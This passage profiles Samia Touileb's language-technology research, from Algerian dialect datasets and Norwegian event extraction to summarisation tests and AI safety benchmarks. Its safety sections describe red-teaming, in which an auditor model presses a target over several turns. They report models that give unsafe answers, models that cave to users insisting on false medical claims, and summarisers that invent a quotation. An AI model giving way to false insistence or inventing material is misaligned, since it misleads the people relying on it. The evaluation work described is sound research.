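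Having the same sentences in different scripts let Touileb and Barnes train models on other languages and compare the results. They chose Persian and Urdu, which use Arabic script but differ in grammar; Hebrew and Maltese, which are related to Arabic but use other scripts; and Standard Arabic, which is similar in both script and language. Script and language similarity interacted in a complicated way when models identified parts of speech, and both mattered less for sentiment. The annotators also added sentiment and topic labels, but these are hard to predict. The best simple classifier reached an F1 of only 53.9 for sentiment.

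Touileb then extended the corpus as sole author. For *NERDz* (Touileb, 2022), two native speakers marked 1,566 names in 1,276 sentences, including those of people, countries, organisations and football clubs. It was the first public dataset of names in Algerian. The better of her two programs scored 65.9 on Latin script, 72.4 on Arabic script and 77.5 on the mixed version. The Latin score was lowest because the program relied on a ready-made list of word representations that lacked 96% of the Latin-script words. This does not explain why the mixed version scored higher than the Arabic one, but with 157 names in the test set, the difference is only a few names.

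*ELNER-DZ* (2025), a dataset from a master's thesis, has since taken the task to a much larger scale, with more than 2 million sentences and 1.9 million names linked to entries in the database Wikidata. Touileb's own later Arabic work has been about telling dialects apart and handling questions in them. Olsen, Touileb and Velldal found in *Arabic dialect identification* (2023) that a standard test set contained identical sentences under different dialect labels, so no classifier could label them all correctly. Fares and Touileb's system for recognising bank customers' requests in several dialects, described in *BabelBot at AraFinNLP2024* (2024), came third in a competition with an F1 of 0.871.

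### From sentences to events

Editors and researchers often want to know what events are reported across thousands of articles, and finding names is not enough for that. Event extraction turns each report into a structured record. In the invented sentence "On Monday, a burglar attacked a guard in Bergen and fled to Sweden," the words "attacked" and "fled" are triggers, which signal events. The people, places and times attached to each event are its arguments.

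| Trigger | Type of event | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| attacked | Attack | attacker: a burglar; target: a guard; place: Bergen; time: Monday |
| fled | Movement | person: a burglar; destination: Sweden |

The burglar has a role in both events. A program that gives each word a single label cannot easily record this, and one that finds the triggers first and then the participants carries any early mistake into the next step. Touileb and her co-authors therefore represented events as a graph, in which triggers and participants are points and a line between two points gives the role, so the burglar is one point with two lines. *EventGraph* (You, Samuel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach, and the same group also applied it to reports of protests. *JSEEGraph* (You, Øvrelid and Touileb, 2023) extended the graph to cover relations between entities, such as who works for whom. In its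 experiments on English, Chinese and Spanish data, predicting everything together helped, and finding the entities was especially useful for assigning roles.

Norwegian was not among those languages because it had no dataset of this kind. Touileb, Murstad and colleagues (2024) created one, *EDEN*, by adapting a widely used English scheme of event types. Annotators marked events in news articles and transcripts of news speech, and the team trained a graph-based parser on this data. Others had already annotated the articles for grammar, names and references to the same person, so researchers can study these together with the events. Touileb is the first of seven authors.

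*NorEventGen* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) replaces the graph with a model that writes the events as structured text. The paper then applies the model to a large collection of unlabelled news to see which kinds of events the Norwegian press reports, a use similar to Touileb's early work on blogs.

### Human and machine summaries

EDEN also supplied the articles for a test of summarisation. For *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) hired three people with backgrounds in journalism or media studies to each summarise the same 63 articles in at most 700 characters per article. Two wrote in Bokmål and one in Nynorsk. The team deliberately did not ask them to agree on the content, since an article has no single correct summary. Two of them then translated all the summaries into the other standard, which gave six summaries per article and 378 in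 total.

The researchers tested nine open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They tried six prompts for each written standard and kept the best result, so the scores somewhat overstate the models' usual performance. They compared each summary with the closest of the three human ones using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. The strongest model, Viking-13B, scored 33.8 in Bokmål and 27.4 in Nynorsk.

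Volunteer colleagues then compared pairs of summaries without knowing which one a person had written. They preferred the human summary in 138 of 146 cases. The models often copied the opening of the article and left out what came later, or repeated a sentence more than ten times. One confused Bill and Hillary Clinton. Another added a quotation from a heart transplant patient. The quotation was not in the article, though the researchers found a similar one in a different news story online.

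The preference is too strong to be chance, but it was found in small open models, some of which repeated the prompt instead of following it. Touileb and colleagues acknowledged that larger commercial models might do better, but left them out so that others could repeat the experiment. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available in late 2026.

ROUGE-L can also give a high score to a summary that shares many words with a human one but gets the main event wrong. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) compares events instead. Suppose an article reports an attack, an escape and an arrest. The human summary mentions the attack and the arrest, and the model's summary mentions the attack and the escape. Both of the model's events are in the article, so neither is made up, but only one matches the human's choice. A single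 word-overlap score would not distinguish these two facts. The event-based method needs a reliable list of events for every text, so any mistake in extracting them affects the score.

### Tools for fact-checkers and editors

Politicians and others make far more claims than fact-checkers can check. In *Automated Claim Detection for Fact-checking*, Sheikhi, Touileb and Khan (2023) trained four Norwegian language models to decide which claims to pass on to a human. They cared most about recall, the share of claims worth checking that the program finds, since a person may never see the ones it discards. NB-BERT_Large had the highest recall. A much simpler classifier had the highest precision, the share of claims passed on that deserved checking. NorBERT2 had the best F1, which combines the two measures. The best choice therefore depends on whether a newsroom is more worried about missing claims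 or wasting time. Touileb also co-wrote a second paper that year, on improving recall.

Her more recent work deals more directly with editors' tasks. The University of Bergen lists papers from 2024 and 2025 on helping editors select articles, including one on whether large language models can pick related stories. It also lists *Personalizing News Headlines with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), by Jiajing Wan, Touileb, Steskal and others. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first looks up relevant material and then gives it to a language model along with the request. The aim here is to adapt a headline to the reader.

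The best-documented link between Touileb's research and daily newsroom practice is a set of prompts that one of Norway's largest media companies shared with her team. The company was already using a language model to summarise its articles, and the team based its instructions to the human writers on the company's prompts. The summarisation paper does not report that the company, or any other newsroom, has used the dataset to test its own system.

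## What has she done and said about AI safety?

Touileb's most direct work on AI safety is TryggLLM, a set of Norwegian prompts for testing whether language models give harmful answers (*trygg* means "safe"). It appeared in May 2026, after she had spent several years lecturing and writing for the public about the risks of language models.

### A safety benchmark for Norwegian

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but most tests of this training are in English, and a model that passes in one language can fail in another. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) describes a test of 39 models with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Llama 3.2 often gave unsafe answers about tax crime in Italian but gave safe ones in the other four languages. Prompts about cannabis, by contrast, drew unsafe answers across models and languages.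 An English result is therefore only a rough guide to how a model behaves in Norwegian.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *When No Benchmark Exists* that NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, has no safety component, and that older collections have only narrow tests for toxicity or bias. They cited NorBench, which Touileb helped build, as an example. NorBench's hurtful-word test can detect insults, but not whether a model would help someone commit fraud.

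For *TryggLLM*, Touileb, Pedersen and Haugen (2026) translated two English benchmark datasets by hand and adapted the content to Norwegian conditions. Translation alone is often not enough. To take an invented example, "call 911" is good advice for chest pains in the US, but the Norwegian ambulance number is 113.

The benchmark has two parts. Four native speakers worked on the prompts in the first part, two writing in Bokmål and two in Nynorsk, each in the standard they preferred. The second part pairs prompts with target responses, all in both standards, so researchers can give a model the same request in Bokmål and Nynorsk and see whether it answers less safely in one of them.

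Touileb and her co-authors then tested existing open Norwegian models and rated the responses by hand. Between 18% and 48% of responses were unsafe, depending on the model. Manual rating is slow, but it avoids the problems with the word list and automatic toxicity score that she and Nozza used in 2022.

### What 18% to 48% means in practice

These percentages are shares of the answers to prompts meant to expose safety problems. Most people who use a chatbot ask for something harmless, so the share of unsafe answers in daily use also depends on how often risky requests occur:

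unsafe share in use = r × u + (1 − r) × v,

where r is the share of requests that are risky, u is the model's unsafe rate on those, and v is its unsafe rate on all others. Suppose that one request in 100 is risky and that the model never answers an ordinary request unsafely. A model with u at 48% would then give an unsafe answer to about one request in 200, and a model with u at 18% to about one in 550. For a chatbot that advises teenagers on mental health, r could be far higher. TryggLLM estimates u for its own mix of prompts, but it cannot supply r.

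Even u may differ in a finished product. A company can lower it by putting a filter in front of the model, and a user who keeps insisting may raise it. A single percentage also gives a mildly offensive answer the same weight as a dangerous one. The models were open Norwegian ones, so we can infer little from the range about the large commercial chatbots.

Even 18% is high for prompts of this kind. An organisation building a public service on one of these models should not rely on the model alone to refuse harmful requests.

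### Simula's tests without an answer key

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, approached the same gap from another direction. Its tool SimpleAudit needs no labelled dataset. It uses three language models: the target is the model under test, the auditor plays a user, and the judge grades the conversation. The auditor starts from a written scenario and presses the target over several turns. For each scenario, the judge gives a grade s from 0 (a critical failure) to 4, and the score for N scenarios is

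score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N) / (4N).

The critical rate, a separate figure, is the share of scenarios graded 0. If model A gets a 3 in each of four scenarios and model B gets 4, 4, 4 and 0, both score 75, but B has failed critically in one scenario out of four.

Without correct answers to compare with, Gautam and colleagues checked whether the tool itself behaves sensibly. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and compared ordinary models with altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. The choice of target also had more influence on the score than the choice of auditor or judge. (On a measure of explained variation called partial η², the values were 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25.)

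They also found that scores settle after about ten runs. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The second figure makes the tool look more reliable than it is, because the nine runs were among the same ten. But single runs of the larger models in the next comparison varied by only about 5 points, so a ten-run average should be accurate to a point or two.

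That comparison tested Borealis against Google's Gemma 3 on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis is a family of models that the National Library of Norway built on Gemma 3. The differences in the table are in percentage points, and a negative number in the last column means Borealis had fewer critical failures than Gemma 3.

| Parameters | Borealis score | Lead over Gemma 3 | Difference in critical rate |
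|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 billion | 43.7 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better at every size except the smallest, where the difference in score is within the noise. But in the scenarios about language, the two families scored about the same, and Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes. A hospital and a language service could therefore reasonably choose different models.

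The largest Borealis model failed critically in 15.3% of the scenarios. This figure is not directly comparable with TryggLLM's 18% to 48%, because the prompts, graders and definitions of failure were all different. Gautam and colleagues warn against comparing even two SimpleAudit scores if the scenarios, auditor or judge have changed. Of these, the auditor matters most. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* explains that a weak auditor misses problems, while a very strong one pushes every model's score towards zero and hides the differences between models.

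In August 2026 the institute published tests of 21 models. According to Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, the best open-weight model failed critically in roughly 20% of its responses when the simulated user kept pressing. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently insisted on something false, 85% to 92% of responses were critical failures. Models often answered correctly at first and gave way later, which a test with one response per prompt would miss. Norwegian training improved the Borealis models' healthcare results by up to 22.8 points, but the two largest were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse than Gemma 3 at resisting false claims.

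SimpleAudit is the better choice for an agency that has to decide between two models and repeat the test after every update. It runs on local computers, so confidential material stays within the agency. Its weak point is the judge, the model that grades the conversations. Gautam and colleagues compared their local judges with GPT-5. The smallest gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as serious failures, compared with about 10% for the two largest. But GPT-5 is itself a language model, and they list calibration against human judgment as a next step.

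TryggLLM already uses human ratings, so it can establish how often people consider a model's answers to a known set of prompts unsafe, though each new model needs another round of manual rating. The two approaches could help each other, since Simula would need human ratings like TryggLLM's to check its judges. Neither is enough to certify that a finished service is safe, because both tested models on their own, while real services usually add filters and sources to look things up in.

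Simula's earlier report *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment* is also relevant to Touileb's benchmark work. It compared five models and found that those with better results on standard language benchmarks tended to do worse on safety. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a good result on a benchmark such as NorBench does not guarantee safe behaviour.

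### Alignment at MediaFutures

The short introduction on Touileb's university profile lists alignment first among her main interests, ahead of bias and fairness. A longer description on the same page starts with bias and fairness and mentions alignment later.

The MediaFutures work package that Touileb co-leads has also sought to hire someone in this area. The University of Oslo's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow in Natural Language Processing* (undated) advertised a three-year post on aligning generative language models to reduce bias and toxicity in their output. MediaFutures was to fund the post, and the work package's leaders were to supervise it. The notice lists Øvrelid as the contact and does not name Touileb.

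The post's two main tasks were adapting datasets that teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and preference optimisation. In preference optimisation, developers show a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and adjust it to make the better one more likely. Developers could use this, for example, to make a model less likely to assume that all nurses are women.

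Touileb's bias studies measured what models had picked up from their training text, while this post was about changing it. TryggLLM could help show whether such training works, provided developers keep its prompts out of the training data.

### Public talks and opinion pieces

Touileb lists 35 talks, panels, interviews and opinion pieces between March 2022 and June 2024. Four are from 2022 and 24 are from 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her audiences included teachers, journalists, business people and high school pupils. Her interest in the risks predates ChatGPT. In April 2022 she gave a talk on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, and discussed opaque and biased models on a University of Bergen podcast.

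Her first listed opinion piece appeared in the trade publication Medier24 in April 2023. She wrote it with Per Christian Magnus, who led a centre for investigative journalism. The University of Bergen's *Careful feeding the AI beast* summarises their argument that journalists and editors should be careful about entering sensitive material into chatbots until more is known about how big technology companies use it. This matters for reporters because they have to protect their sources.

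In July, Morgenbladet published a piece by Lison and Touileb (2023), *Chat GPT egner seg dårlig til eksamenssensuren* ("ChatGPT is poorly suited to grading exams"). In October, the research news site forskning.no published an interview with her titled "Språkteknologi på villspor: Drømmer kvinner om å bli voldtatt?" ("Language technology astray: Do women dream of being raped?"). The headline echoes a template from her study with Nozza, "The women dream of being ___". The same month, the broadcaster TV 2 interviewed her for a report on its role in society, titled, in translation, "Artificial intelligence demands openness and integrity".

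Her November 2023 slides for a seminar on AI and intellectual property give a fuller account of her views. They are brief notes that often end in question marks, so it is not always clear which ideas she held and which she only raised for discussion. On one slide, Touileb suggested that people who use Copilot, a tool that writes program code, might pay less attention, as drivers of "self-driving" cars do.

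She then discussed OpenAI's customised chatbots. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had made one that advised young entrepreneurs. To create it, he uploaded his own presentations and described how it should behave. Touileb asked whether this was at last the utopia in which everyone has servants "without moral qualms", and wondered about a world in which everyone looks out only for themselves. She expected everyone would soon get a "tailor-made agent" controlled by a few large actors. She also expected organisations to train AI systems on their internal documents, with the suppliers promising not to use the data.

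The slides present two possible problems, that the technology exists and the way "we" make economic decisions, without choosing between them. The notes that follow give more space to the second. She wrote that if society tells people to do anything for money, there will be more cynical uses of AI. She mentioned the Hollywood strike as an example of people fighting for their rights.

In what she called an exaggerated analysis, she outlined two responses, restricting the technology and encouraging a more critical attitude towards it. Under the second, she asked whether a "fake" book is acceptable if it is good and breaks no other rules. For the way forward, she listed "AI alignment", models that can plan (with a question mark), new intellectual property law and proactive policy. She admitted that she knew too little about the legal side. On her last slide, she asked how radical the new laws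 would have to be, whether they could be made at all, and how strict to be. The options ranged from open source, through legal but expensive, to public, state or military control, and finally a ban.

Two months later she spoke to teachers in the Bergen area. She opened *Læring i språkmodellenes tid* ("Learning in the age of language models") with a passage from GPT-3.5 about "a recent study" in which chatbots raised student engagement by 20% and academic performance by 15%. The study is unnamed, so readers cannot check the figures.

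In the slides, she described how teachers could use language models to plan lessons and make exercises for individual students, how students could get summaries and explanations, and how administrators could analyse course evaluations. She also warned of bias, threats to privacy and data security, and the risk that students would come to depend on the tools and stop thinking critically. Yet she listed critical thinking among the skills that students could practise with a language model. She did not resolve this tension in the slides, but her recommendations suggest how she would handle it. She advised schools to combine the models with traditional teaching, agree on ethical guidelines before using them, and keep learning as the technology changes.

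Her later listed talks include "Ethics and AI" at the consultancy KPMG in May 2024 and a keynote in June 2024, "Questioning the Machine: Decisions, Bias, and Fairness in AI". In 2025 she received her faculty's dissemination award and joined the Young Academy of Norway, according to *Academic Morning Coffee with Samia Touileb*, the University of Bergen's announcement of a public conversation with her on 4 March 2026. The announced questions included how to evaluate the safety of language models and whether they can be adapted to "our" ethical, cultural and societal values. Her slides and the listed titles of her talks contain no statement on catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI.
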